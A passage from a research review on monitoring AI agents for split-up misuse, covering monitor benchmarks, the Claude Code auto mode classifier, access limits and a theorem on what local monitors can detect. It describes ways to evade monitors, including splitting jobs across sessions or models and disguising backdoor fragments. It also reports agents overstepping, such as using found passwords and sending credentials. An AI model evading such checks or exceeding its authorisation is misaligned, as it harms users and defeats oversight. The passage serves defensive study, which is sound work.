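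| 67 | Commits to sending the company's financial data to the attacker (O) | On time |
| 68 | Sends the data (X) | On time |
| 71 | Reports that it has finished | Late |

A flag at message 25 could stop the phishing emails, but it gets the same score as a flag at message 67, by which time the agent has collected employees' passwords and logged in with one. The interval score measures only whether a flag came in time to stop the final step.

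### Good detection, poor timing

Action-framed monitors rated how malicious the agent's current action was, while content-framed monitors rated the requests and other material in the conversation. These results are for four monitors running on Gemma 4, with the share flagged on time measured at a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

| What the monitor rates | AUC, split jobs | AUC, injections | Split jobs flagged on time |
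|---|---|---|---|
| Action, from the current message only | 0.90 | 0.92 | 33% |
| Action, from the full transcript | 0.95 | 0.99 | 43% |
| Action, from quotes that a first model call picks out | 0.95 | 0.99 | 50% |
| Content, from the full transcript | 0.96 | 0.52 | 17% |

The content-framed monitor was slightly better on split jobs but close to guessing on injections. Every injection transcript contains the planted instruction, including the benign ones in which the agent ignores it, so a monitor that rates the content finds something malicious in all of them. This is good evidence for judging actions when a defender doesn't know what kind of attack to expect.

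A monitor that judges actions still needs the history of a job. On all nine models compared, a stateful monitor had a higher AUC on split jobs than a stateless one, by 0.033 to 0.089. Part of that difference may come from framing, because the stateful monitor rated content and the stateless one rated actions. When both rate actions, the gain is 0.023 to 0.066, based on the published scores. A single agent did every step in these transcripts, so the benchmark doesn't test jobs spread over several subagents.

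All the monitors were bad at locating the harm in split jobs. Even with a stronger model, Qwen3.6, the best one flagged only 54% on time. These scores are somewhat inflated, because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best timing on the test transcripts. When they set the threshold beforehand, the action-framed monitor with the full transcript flagged only 21% on time, down from 43%. It flagged 74% of the harmful jobs too early and fewer than 1% too late.

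Early flags are less of a failure than they appear from the score. Of the 21 that the researchers examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or looking for a target's credentials. Two were on steps that were already harmful, and one was unjustified. Still, a monitor that flags preparation loses much of the advantage of judging consequential actions.

It is also hard to say where harm begins. An AI model labelled the message where each harm window starts, and a model from another company did the same for 40 of the transcripts. They marked the same message in 27 of the 40. In the other 13, they differed on whether an action was harmful at all.

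Each refusal twin copies a harmful transcript up to a point, then has the agent refuse to continue. The twins test whether a monitor distinguishes a harmful request from a harmful act. When the refusal came at the first harmful step, action-framed monitors still flagged 28–48% of the twins on most models. The content-framed monitor with the full transcript flagged 82–99% on nine models, and usually scored the refusal at least 8 out of 10. These flags count as false positives because the agent did no harm, but a provider might still want some of them because the user asked for something harmful.

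In another test, a model reworded the agent's commentary to make it look harmless but left the tool calls unchanged. With up to five attempts on each of 40 split jobs, it got one job past the action-framed monitor. Rewording alone therefore rarely fooled the monitor, though a real attacker could also change the actions.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code already judges actions before they run. It used to ask the user to approve commands and file changes, and users said yes about 93% of the time. When auto mode is on, a classifier now makes most of those decisions, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic started making auto mode the default on individual and team plans in August 2026.

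The agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without a check by the classifier. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and subagent launches, unless a user's own rule already allows them.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to allow an action, and the tools' outputs because they may contain planted instructions. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it would block the action, a second stage reasons through the same material before deciding.

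Work that goes to a subagent gets two further checks. A subagent takes its instructions from the orchestrator, so a classifier that watched only the subagent would treat those instructions as the user's. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the orchestrator delegates it, while the user's request is still available, and can refuse it. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, in case a planted instruction hijacked it partway through. If the classifier finds a problem, the orchestrator still gets the results, but with a warning.

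Anthropic tested the classifier on real actions by its own staff's agents, and on synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | False positives on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes further than the user wanted, for example by using a password it happened to find. The 17% is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 0.4% is a rate per action, so a workflow with many subagents has more chances of a false alarm. A block doesn't usually end the job, though. The agent learns why and can try a safer approach, and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

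In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence as consent. For example, it might treat a user's request to clean up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

People are much worse than auto mode at stopping dangerous commands, at least when they are tired of approving requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose own files were at risk.

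These results are about agents that exceed their user's wishes, which is a different problem from misuse. The classifier checks whether the user authorised an action, and an intruder who tells an agent to test stolen logins has authorised it. Anthropic saw this problem in an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. According to Anthropic, defences built around the user's intent detect nothing unusual when the user gives the instruction.

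Auto mode now has some rules that the user's consent can't override, including one against sending secrets to outsiders, but the user can still switch to another mode. The 17% miss rate therefore doesn't indicate how many intruders a similar system would miss. A monitor for misuse would have to check whether an action harms someone else, as the monitors in the October benchmark do.

### Limiting what agents can reach

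A defender can also restrict an agent's access without judging anyone's intent. Anthropic concludes that only such restrictions would have worked in the exercise with the cloud credentials. They would have kept the credentials out of the agent's reach and blocked the upload regardless of its purpose. In the server example, the company could let its agents connect only to its own 40 servers, and an honest tester would never notice the restriction.

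Claude Cowork's agent could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. An outside report showed that a malicious file could get Claude to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account through that address. Anthropic now blocks requests that don't carry the session's own credential. Its engineers concluded that approving an address also approves everything an agent can do there.

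Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measured how much unnecessary access agent defences leave open. They took 97 harmless tasks, such as updating a rent payment after reading a letter from the landlord. For each task they generated tool calls that it didn't need, such as redirecting another payment to a stranger, and recorded which calls each defence would allow. Their measure is

leakage = weight of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ weight of all the unneeded calls.

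Reading the wrong file has a weight of 1, and an irreversible action that involves money or another person has a weight of 27. If a task's only unneeded calls are one such file read and one irreversible payment, a defence that blocks only the payment has a leakage of 1/28, or about 4%, while a defence that blocks only the file read has a leakage of 27/28, or about 96%.

Leakage was 36% with a simple list of permitted tools that set no limits on how the agent used them. It was 30% with auto mode, although Sharma and colleagues could test that only on the calls that its agent agreed to make. Four other defences had leakage between 8% and 13%, but they also refused 4–39% of the calls that the tasks required. With rules written from the correct answers, leakage was 0.2%. Tight limits are therefore possible when someone knows in advance exactly what a job needs, but people often give work to an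 agent without knowing that.

Access limits also work only if someone other than the attacker sets them. A company can restrict its own agents, and a provider can restrict code that runs on its servers, but an intruder who runs an orchestrator on their own computer chooses its permissions. Access limits therefore protect well against hijacked agents and dishonest employees, but poorly against a customer who pays only to use a model.

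### Harm without a harmful act

Some misuse has no decisive action for a monitor to catch. The benchmark's labelling rules don't count research from public sources, or drafts that the agent never sends, as concretely harmful actions. The AI rater applied these rules and found no such action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful split jobs, or 9%. Pramod and colleagues leave out these jobs, which have no harm window, when they calculate recall and interval scores, but a company using the monitor would still have to deal with them.

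Reading and summarising can be harmful in themselves. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, Claude's tasks included analysing stolen data. An agent can do much of that by opening files and writing notes in a project folder, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. A monitor that treated reading as a consequential action would have to judge almost everything an agent does.

Other actions are harmful only because of whose system they affect. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, studied this with 128 maintenance tasks for Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. A typical task was to delete old files from a shared system, where the request did not specify that the agent should touch only the user's own files. The products' permission checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions outside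 the permitted scope.

The checkers mostly lacked the information they needed. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. Stronger models didn't reliably help. When the checkers judged the same actions again with a statement of the scope, their miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they also blocked fewer legitimate actions. The benchmark's requests are deliberately vague and the added statements were complete, so both the problem and the improvement may be smaller in ordinary use.

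Even a clear rule can be useless if the checker's input doesn't show who owns the target. A command to cancel a computing job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool output. In a separate test with the scope stated, Yang and colleagues found that checkers missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without the tool outputs and 4% with them. Auto mode withholds tool outputs from its classifier to protect it from planted instructions, so the classifier loses some of the information about ownership.

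In the server example, mapping the servers is preparation, and the summary is a document the agent returns to whoever requested it. Neither would normally count as harmful under the benchmark's rules, even though the summary may be what the intruder wants most. The remaining step is the credential check, which is unauthorised access if the intruder orders it but routine work if the security team does.

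To tell the two apart, a monitor would need a statement of scope from the servers' owner, such as the signed permission described earlier. It could then refuse the intruder's first login attempt, however the orchestrator had divided the work.

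## The view that the traffic may contain no usable signal

A signed permission helps because it adds a fact that the agents' messages don't contain. Sceptics argue that without such facts, a monitor may have no usable signal. If the pieces of a malicious job look like the pieces of honest jobs in everything a monitor sees, no monitor with that view can separate them, however capable its model is. Hu and Wang (2026) formalised this argument as a theorem in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*.

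### A limit on every monitor

The theorem uses total variation distance, which measures how much two kinds of traffic differ. It is the largest gap, over all possible sets of messages, between the share of malicious pieces that fall into a set and the share of benign pieces that do. If 6% of malicious pieces and 1% of benign pieces mention a certain login page, and the pieces are otherwise alike, the distance is 0.05. A distance of 0 means every message is equally common in both kinds of traffic, and a distance of 1 means no message appears in both.

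Let ε be this distance. For any monitor that reads a single piece,

recall − false-positive rate ≤ ε.

The proof is short. Let a(m) be the share of malicious pieces that consist of message m, b(m) the share of benign pieces that do, and φ(m) the probability, from 0 to 1, that the monitor flags m. Recall is the sum of φ(m)a(m) over all messages, and the false-positive rate is the sum of φ(m)b(m), so

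recall − false-positive rate = Σ φ(m)[a(m) − b(m)].

Flagging a message that is more common in benign traffic lowers this sum, so a monitor that maximizes the sum never flags one. For the remaining messages, φ(m) is at most 1. The sum is therefore at most the total of a(m) − b(m) over the messages that are more common in malicious traffic, which is ε. This bound holds regardless of the monitor's size or training.

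With ε at 0.05 and a false-positive rate of 1%, recall is at most 6%. A monitor that flags every mention of the login page reaches this limit if 6% of malicious pieces and 1% of benign ones mention it. Other differences of the same size are less useful. If 51% of malicious pieces and 46% of benign ones mentioned the page, ε would still be 0.05, but a monitor limited to 1% false positives could flag only about one mention in 46, and its recall would be 1.1%.

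Hu and Wang show that AUC can't exceed 0.5 + ε, so a high AUC proves that the pieces differ, but a low one may only reflect a bad monitor. The theorem doesn't establish whether ε is small in real traffic, and Hu and Wang did not estimate it directly.

### Weak signals can add up

Most jobs have several pieces. If the pieces are independent, the distance between a malicious set of n pieces and a benign set is at most nε. With an ε of 0.05, seven pieces give a distance of at most 0.35, which raises the ceiling on recall from 6% for one piece to 36% at the same false-positive rate. At 20 pieces, nε reaches 1 and the bound no longer limits recall.

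The signal and the rule determine how much of this a monitor can use. These figures continue the invented example in which 6% of malicious pieces and 1% of benign ones mention the login page.

| Pieces in the job | The monitor flags the job if | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The piece mentions the page | 6% | 1% |
| 7 | At least one piece does | 35% | 6.8% |
| 7 | At least two pieces do | 6.2% | 0.2% |
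| 50 | At least three pieces do | 58% | 1.4% |

A monitor that flags a job if any single piece looks suspicious gains recall partly by raising more false alarms. Hu and Wang prove that if each piece has a false-positive rate of α, this kind of monitor's recall for a whole job of n pieces is at most n(α + ε). They leave open how well a monitor can do by scoring the pieces together. Counting mentions works fairly well in the last row of the table, and Brown and colleagues' cross-account monitor also relies on accumulating evidence.

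However, the monitor has to identify which pieces belong together, and each piece has to add new evidence. A security tester might mention the client's login page in all 50 pieces. A monitor that treated those mentions as independent evidence would rate the tester as almost certainly an intruder because of one fact about the client.

### When only the combination differs

If ε is 0, counting suspicious pieces can't help, because nε is also 0. But the relationship between the pieces may still help distinguish malicious jobs from honest ones. Suppose a job has two subtasks, each naming one of two servers. Each server comes up half the time in honest and malicious jobs alike, so neither subtask alone reveals which kind of job it belongs to. In honest jobs the two choices are independent and match half the time, while in malicious jobs they always match.

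Hu and Wang tested this view with distributed backdoors, in which an attacker plants parts of a harmful program in several agents' messages and a final agent assembles and runs it. When the program was only split, the trained detector that comes with AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, still had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.84 on single pieces. When the researchers also disguised each piece as ordinary text, the AUC fell to about 0.50, and it stayed there when they joined the pieces into one longer text. A monitor that checked whether the pieces could be grouped and ordered into a single object had an AUC of 1.000.

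They also ran disguised attacks on four open-weight models. Without a defence, 58% to 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model, and monitors that read each piece separately didn't lower those rates. A check that decoded and assembled the program before it ran stopped every attack, but the researchers had given it the attacker's encoding. On one of the four models, a monitor that had all the pieces but not the encoding stopped none of 50 attacks, and a language model that tried to reconstruct the program caught 6 of 50. This suggests that checking the whole plan isn't enough, since a monitor can have every piece and still fail to identify the program they form.

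The experiments are narrower than the theorem. Most attacks had three pieces, all of them parts of a program, and the attacker was an outsider who had tampered with someone else's agents. Some of the disguised pieces also kept traces of their origin. In the main set of tests, a simple monitor that checked pieces one at a time had an AUC of about 0.60, so ε was at least 0.10.

The perfect score on AgentDojo also calls for caution, because honest subagents produce parts that fit together too. When the researchers added ordinary programming work to the benign traffic, a monitor that checked the combined text for code ranked the honest work as more suspicious than the attacks, with an AUC of 0.09.

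*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for a different relation between pieces, by checking whether one user has collected the components of something harmful. Experts first list the components of each kind of attack. After every session, the monitor adds any components the model supplied to the user's inventory. It flags the user when the inventory covers a chosen fraction of any list. If a list has six components and the threshold is half, a user who obtained one component in each of three months would be flagged in the third month.

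Irrelevant sessions add nothing to the inventory, so an attacker can't hide the components among ordinary work. But the inventory never shrinks, so an honest web developer who builds a login page in March and a program for sending email in June would have both on record, and both kinds of code are among the phishing components. The method also assumes that the attacker stays on one account.

Isak and Dressman also measured how often models help with a harmful project when its subtasks are split across sessions. In 1,080 attempts to get nine models to help with two harmful projects, the success rate was 18.7% when all the subtasks came in one prompt, 26% when they came one after another in a conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a new session. Refusals became less common as the subtasks were separated, which suggests that seeing them together had prompted some of the refusals. Splitting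 made no meaningful difference for two of the nine models.

### When only permission differs

The theorem applies to any view, including a complete record of the workflow. If the security team and the intruder in the server example differ only in whether they have permission, ε is 0 even for the complete record, so neither counting the pieces nor comparing them can distinguish the team from the intruder.

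A fact from outside the traffic raises ε. Suppose 90% of security teams can show a valid permission from the servers' owner and 2% of intruders can. A monitor that flags every job without one would have a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The theorem still holds, but ε is now at least 0.88 because the monitor's input includes the permission.

It is unclear how often real workflows are this similar. An intruder may, for example, be working on an unfamiliar network or have a list of passwords that no employee would have. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* reports the closest test, in which a monitor ended up no better than guessing, but one monitor's failure doesn't prove that ε was 0.

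### Where the argument came from

The sceptical argument is older than today's agents. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a filter that checks each of a model's answers. Someone who knows how the parts of a harmful program fit together can ask for each part in a separate conversation. Every part may be acceptable, and the filter has no access to the other parts or to the plan for combining them. Even a filter that permits only two different answers could let a forbidden text through one bit at a time. The paper concludes that filtering can't guarantee safety unless it severely restricts what the model is useful for.

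Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledged that the attacker has to know which parts to request and how to combine them, which is sometimes most of the work. For example, a model that will print any letter doesn't help someone spell out a text, because they must already know the text to request the right letters. The argument is therefore strongest when the pieces contain skilled work that the attacker can't do alone. Glukhov and colleagues still recommended defences, treating misuse as a computer security problem and using tools such as access controls and user monitoring.

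A year later, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured what an attacker learns from harmless-looking answers. If the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question rises from p to p′, then

leakage = p′ log(p′/p).

A rise from 25% to 90% gives a leakage of about 1.15 (using natural logarithms). In the experiments, small models queried a larger one to answer dangerous biology and chemistry questions that a guard model had flagged as unsafe. On biology, with Mistral 7B as the attacker, splitting the questions gave an average leakage of 0.95, against 0.43 for a well-known jailbreak method, and set off about a third as many flags. On chemistry, the same attacker's advantage was too small to be statistically reliable.

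Their theory also bounds how leakage accumulates. If each answer leaks at most λ, then k answers leak at most kλ, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. The provider can keep λ low by withholding answers at random, but honest users lose answers too. Suppose the provider wants to limit leakage to 1 over 20 independent answers, so λ is 0.05. If the worst answer would leak 0.5, the provider can answer only one question in ten, even for an honest student who asks the same questions.

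### When no one holds all the pieces

A provider can avoid some of these problems by linking a customer's conversations, but not if the customer sends the other pieces elsewhere. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies jobs that combine a difficult but harmless step with an easy but harmful one. The attacker gives the difficult step to a strong commercial model and the harmful step to a weaker open-weight model that rarely refuses.

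In one experiment, the goal was to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote the code without being told about the flaw, and Llama 2 70B then added the flaw. Together they succeeded in 43% of 300 cases. Llama alone succeeded in 2% with a single prompt and 3% when it did both steps, and Claude alone never succeeded. The gain was smaller with some other open models. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, went from 25% alone to 31% with Claude's help. Claude had written the programming questions and GPT-4 judged the results, so the exact rates are less reliable than the large improvement for Llama.

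This is the clearest example of traffic with no usable signal. Anthropic would have received an ordinary programming question that an honest programmer could have sent word for word. Anthropic would have had no other pieces of the task to compare it with, and even a perfectly behaved model would have helped.

Attackers do use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group of accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing messages and malware, and asked it how to automate more of the work with the Chinese model DeepSeek. In Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo says the use of several models leaves investigators with "just a glimpse" of how attackers use any one of them.

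The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* that attackers would run models on their own computers within a year, so AI companies would lose even their partial view of the activity. That has happened only in part. Anthropic was still describing large operations on its service in September 2026. But Britain's cyber agency has since linked the falling cost of attacks partly to open models.

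### Sharing leads between providers

Providers could recover some of the missing evidence by sharing information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have since exchanged material such as jailbreak collections, and the forum plans to try sharing with companies outside it. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the forum to combat Chinese competitors that copy their models' abilities.

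Others are starting similar projects. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance announced plans in August for an exchange of findings about threats involving agents. Legal uncertainty may slow this work. Meserole (2026), who directs the forum, told a US congressional committee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that companies need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export law lets them share. Meserole also advised focusing on meaningful signals rather than volume.

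A defender would need to match live requests across providers to reassemble a split job, but the forum's public descriptions don't mention doing this. Matching would be easiest if the attacker used the same email address, payment card or network address with both providers. If the attacker kept the accounts separate, the providers could compare only the requests themselves, and sharing those would expose many honest customers' work. If one of the models runs on the attacker's own computer, no provider has a record of that part of the job.

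### Careless attackers

The best reply to the sceptics is that real attackers leave traces that a perfect attacker would not. Someone in the group that asked about DeepSeek had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address reportedly also used for phishing. Another group, apparently Russian-speaking criminals, posted evidence of their activities on Telegram and worked on the same code in several conversations. After Anthropic exposed an operation, OpenAI used details in Anthropic's report to connect it with one OpenAI had disrupted in 2024.

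These cases also give the sceptics some support. OpenAI says its models refused clearly malicious requests, so the attackers mostly made requests that were innocuous on their own and probably used the results elsewhere. It places much of this activity in a "gray zone" that includes translating text, modifying code and building websites. The evidence that exposed the attackers often came from links between conversations or from outside the service.

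A company's reports can include only the attackers it found, so they can't show what share of attackers are careless. A fairer test would start with attacks that victims or outside investigators discovered, then count how many of the attackers' accounts the provider had already flagged. OpenAI gives no such figure.

Attackers can also learn what to avoid from published detection signs. After people began to treat long dashes as a mark of AI writing, one scam network asked ChatGPT to leave them out. An orchestrator could apply a precaution like that to every message it sends, including those where a person would have forgotten it.

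## Whether the tests compare malicious splits with benign ones

Reported scores for the monitors described so far range from near perfect to no better than guessing. Some of that spread may come from differences in the benign cases each test uses. If every attack in a test splits its task but most of the benign traffic does not, a monitor can score well just by detecting splitting. That monitor will also flag legitimate orchestration in real use.

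Suppose that in a hypothetical test, every attack uses subagents and so do 5% of the benign workflows. A monitor that flags every workflow with subagents would have a recall of 100%, a false-positive rate of 5% and an AUC of 0.975, even though it doesn't measure harm. At a company where 60% of benign workflows use subagents, its false-positive rate would be 60%. The rate would also vary by tool. In the *SWE Atlas* trials, Claude Code delegated almost every time and Gemini CLI almost never, so this monitor would have flagged nearly all of Claude Code's work and about 1% of Gemini CLI's.

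Subject matter can mislead a monitor in the same way. In the first experiment of their cross-account study, Brown and colleagues measured whether a monitor could tell cybersecurity tasks from software tasks. In their main test, the benign traffic came from ordinary coding and web agents. A monitor could do well on both tests by recognising security work, but it would then flag the security team in the server example as well as the intruder.

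*SkillGate* (2026) reports false alarms of this kind in a comparison of ways to detect malicious skills, which are instruction files that coding agents load. Two existing scanners matched security-related words, and both flagged harmless documentation that contained them. One avoided most false alarms only by being so strict about what it flagged that it missed 82% of the malicious files. It still flagged 11 of 1,500 benign files and rated all 11 critical.

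Researchers sometimes find that their own monitor detects something other than its target. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tests a monitor meant to detect customers who copy a model by collecting its answers through many accounts. It concludes that the monitor detects a shift in topic, not copying.

### A benchmark that splits both sides

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown et al., 2025) introduced Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). This benchmark comes closest to a fair test because the same model split its safe and unsafe questions and both sets cover similar topics.

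The safe questions come from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge that leading models almost never refuse. The unsafe questions are WMDP questions that GPT-4.1 rewrote to be more dangerous. The researchers kept a rewritten question only if several strong models gave the same answer, safety-trained Claude models refused it, and two weaker models usually got it wrong. This left 50 biology questions, about 1% of the candidates, and the researchers made another 15 on cybersecurity.

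A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then split questions from both sets into sub-questions. A monitor had to judge whether each sub-question came from a safe or an unsafe question. Signs of splitting did not help it tell the two apart, since both sets had them.

| What the monitor judged | Monitor | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single queries | Llama Guard 3, as released | 0.60 |
| Single queries | Llama Guard 3, trained on a fifth of the sub-questions | 0.76 |
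| Single queries | Llama 3 70B, a larger general model | 0.71 |
| A user's history | Llama Guard 3, trained as above | 0.79 |
| A user's history | Llama 3 70B | 0.86 |

In the last two rows, the trained guard model scores every query, and the monitor keeps each user's 30 highest-scoring queries in a buffer. When a new query arrives, a model reads the buffer, starting with the most suspicious entry, and labels the user harmful or benign. If the label is harmful, the provider refuses that user's later requests. The larger model gained much more from the history than the guard model did.

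An attacker can dilute harmful queries with harmless ones. This defeats a monitor that reads only the latest queries, while the buffer keeps older evidence if it scored high enough. But even with the buffer, added benign queries raised false alarms for every classifier in the study. When one query in 100 was harmful and the threshold gave 90% recall, 87% of the buffer's flags were wrong, against more than 98% for a monitor that judged queries singly. (The paper labels these figures false-positive rates, but each equals one minus the precision.)

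The buffer could also make honest people who use a model heavily look suspicious. If 5% of a biology student's queries look suspicious, the buffer will contain one such query after 20 queries and 20 after 400. Those 20 fill two thirds of the buffer, even though the student's behaviour hasn't changed.

An AUC of 0.86 is good evidence that some signal remains when both benign and unsafe questions are split. The signal is probably how dangerous the content is, because the unsafe questions are by design the ones Claude refused. BSD therefore can't show whether a monitor can distinguish between two people who ask the same thing for different reasons. It also has no agents or tools, and its benign splits are artificial. In the same study, splitting WMDP questions made models less accurate, so an honest user would have had little reason to do it.

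The monitors, Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3, are also old (both date from 2024), and a current monitor would probably do better. But a current model could also write less revealing sub-questions, so an updated test might give higher or lower scores.

### Transcripts that give themselves away by length

A monitor may be able to score well on a test without reading the content. R-Judge is a benchmark of agent transcripts labeled safe or unsafe. Hu and Wang built a classifier that used only the length of each transcript, and it reached an AUC of 0.940, about 96% of the score of a classifier that used the full text. Its AUC was 0.895 on subject areas left out of its training. On attacks that matched the benign transcripts in length, its AUC was 0.500, which is no better than chance.

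Tests of split attacks are especially prone to this problem because delegation adds instructions and reports, which can change a job's length. But a monitor doesn't necessarily use every shortcut in the data. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) examines LinuxArena, a collection of transcripts in which agents run commands and some carry out attacks. For one agent model, the length of the commands alone identified attacks with an AUC of 0.943, and their vocabulary did so with an AUC of 0.955. In another part of the collection, the researchers compared transcripts of roughly similar length. There, length gave an AUC of only 0.607, while a monitor that read the actions reached 0.896, so the monitor was using more than length.

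The October benchmark has a milder version of the problem. Pramod and colleagues compare benign split jobs, which average 27.6 messages, with harmful ones, which average 42.1 including extra benign requests. At those lengths, a monitor that flagged 1% of messages at random would flag about a quarter of the benign jobs and a third of the harmful ones.

Length can't explain most of the monitors' success there, however. In a check on 50 harmful jobs and their benign counterparts, a monitor had an AUC of about 0.88 after reading only eight messages of each. Most of its first flags fell on the user's requests. This suggests that the monitor could often identify harmful jobs early from their subject, which should worry honest security testers.

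### A monitor that detected ordinary administration

In August 2026, a developer with a business in agent monitoring reported in a forum post that their monitor blocked 50.0% of harmful sessions and 48.8% of closely matched benign ones. Its rules flagged actions that both harmful agents and people who maintain servers take, such as changing system folders or running commands with administrator rights. One rule fired on 33 harmful and 33 benign sessions.

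Demoting these rules cut false alarms to 4.7% but also cut detection of harmful sessions to 9.1%. A flag became slightly stronger evidence of harm, with its likelihood ratio rising from 1.02, which is almost no evidence, to 1.9. The developer considers the change no real improvement.

This is one developer's account of their own system, so it is weak evidence of how often other monitors fail in this way. The results reflect badly on the developer's product, which makes exaggeration less likely, and they fit Sophos' finding that ordinary coding agents set off rules written for intruders. The exact gap of 1.2 points is unreliable, because a test would need about 13,000 independent sessions of each kind to distinguish a gap that small from zero.

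### How the main tests compare

The table covers the main tests of split or multi-agent misuse discussed so far.

| Test | Are the benign cases split? | Same tools? | Same subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 2025 benchmark | Yes, by the same model | No tools on either side | Similar topics, but less dangerous questions |
| Pramod and colleagues, with jobs from DecomposedHarm | Yes, into similar lists of requests | Yes | Sometimes, mainly in the opening requests |
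| Ahad and colleagues, company plans | Yes, by the same orchestrator | Yes, but simulated | Yes, in eight plans |
| Brown and colleagues, cross-account monitor | No, ordinary agent runs | Partly | No |
| *TwinGate* | Yes, by the same models | Requests only | No |
| *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* | No, single requests | Requests only | Yes |
| Hu and Wang, distributed backdoors | Yes, among the same number of agents | Yes | Partly, since most benign reports contain no code |
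| Cai and colleagues, multi-agent attacks | No benign workflows | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Guru and colleagues, banned accounts | No benign accounts | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Ahad and colleagues' eight plans best meet these criteria, but they differ from the attacks in scope or destination, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of authority. None of the tests compares the same jobs across several orchestration tools.

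Monitors tend to score lower when the benign examples more closely resemble the malicious ones. The clearest evidence comes from a comparison within one benchmark, which keeps the monitor models and most of the text the same. When Pramod and colleagues replaced the ordinary benign jobs with twins that refuse at the first harmful step, the AUC of a content-framed monitor fell from 0.96 to 0.59 and that of an action-framed one from 0.95 to 0.83. The twins still have a malicious user, so even this comparison doesn't include honest orchestration.

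### The missing test

A better test would use matched pairs in which only purpose or authority differs. Researchers could build a small company network in a laboratory and write 200 jobs like the server example. Two people would do each job with the same model and tools. One would have the owner's permission to look for weaknesses, and the other would play an intruder trying to get into the same servers. In other pairs, researchers could give both people permission but tell one to sell the findings.

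The two people should receive the same task but write their own requests. If they followed the same script, no monitor could beat an AUC of 0.5. If they used their own wording, any consistent difference would come from their roles, and the test would measure how much a person's purpose shows in their requests. A few scripted pairs would still be a useful check, because a monitor that beats 0.5 on them must be using something the researchers left in by accident, like the template text in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*.

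The researchers would then run each pair through several orchestration tools, such as Claude Code, Codex and one they wrote themselves. In each tool, they would forbid, allow or require delegation. They would set the monitor's threshold using some of the tools and test the monitor on another, so that it couldn't succeed by relying on patterns specific to one tool.

Before testing any monitor, the researchers should try to separate the pairs using only length, vocabulary or the number of subagents. If one of these works, they need to find out whether the difference comes from the person's role or from a fault in the setup. They should also check that no single subtask reveals the attack, as Kothamasu and colleagues did with guard models that were not used to write the subtasks. They should do this after filling in the details, because in Kothamasu and colleagues' benchmark a neutral instruction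 to add a row to a table became openly harmful when the row was a backdated entry in an audit log.

Each monitor would run once with the traffic alone and once with the owner's signed permission added, or a note that none exists. The improvement would show how much the extra evidence helps. In a simple precedent, *The Oversight Gap* (2026), monitors were right about 50% of the time on records that contained nothing to tell the two cases apart, whether the record had 2 turns or 64. With a paired record and the relevant rule, they were right 86% of the time at 16 turns. But two of the seven models lost up to 39 percentage points as the records grew from 2 to 64 turns, and their results on short records did not predict the drop. The test therefore needs long workflows as well as short ones.

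The permission should name the targets as well as the tools. In the forum developer's experiments, an honest list of permitted tools cut false alarms from 41.7% to zero but also cut detection from 74% to zero, because the harmful agents never needed a tool outside the list.

Results should come with a breakdown by tool and by number of subagents. These invented figures show why.

| Subagents | Monitor A, malicious flagged | Monitor A, benign flagged | Monitor B, malicious flagged | Monitor B, benign flagged |
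|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 18% | 60% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 47% | 62% | 5% |
| 10 | 90% | 88% | 58% | 7% |

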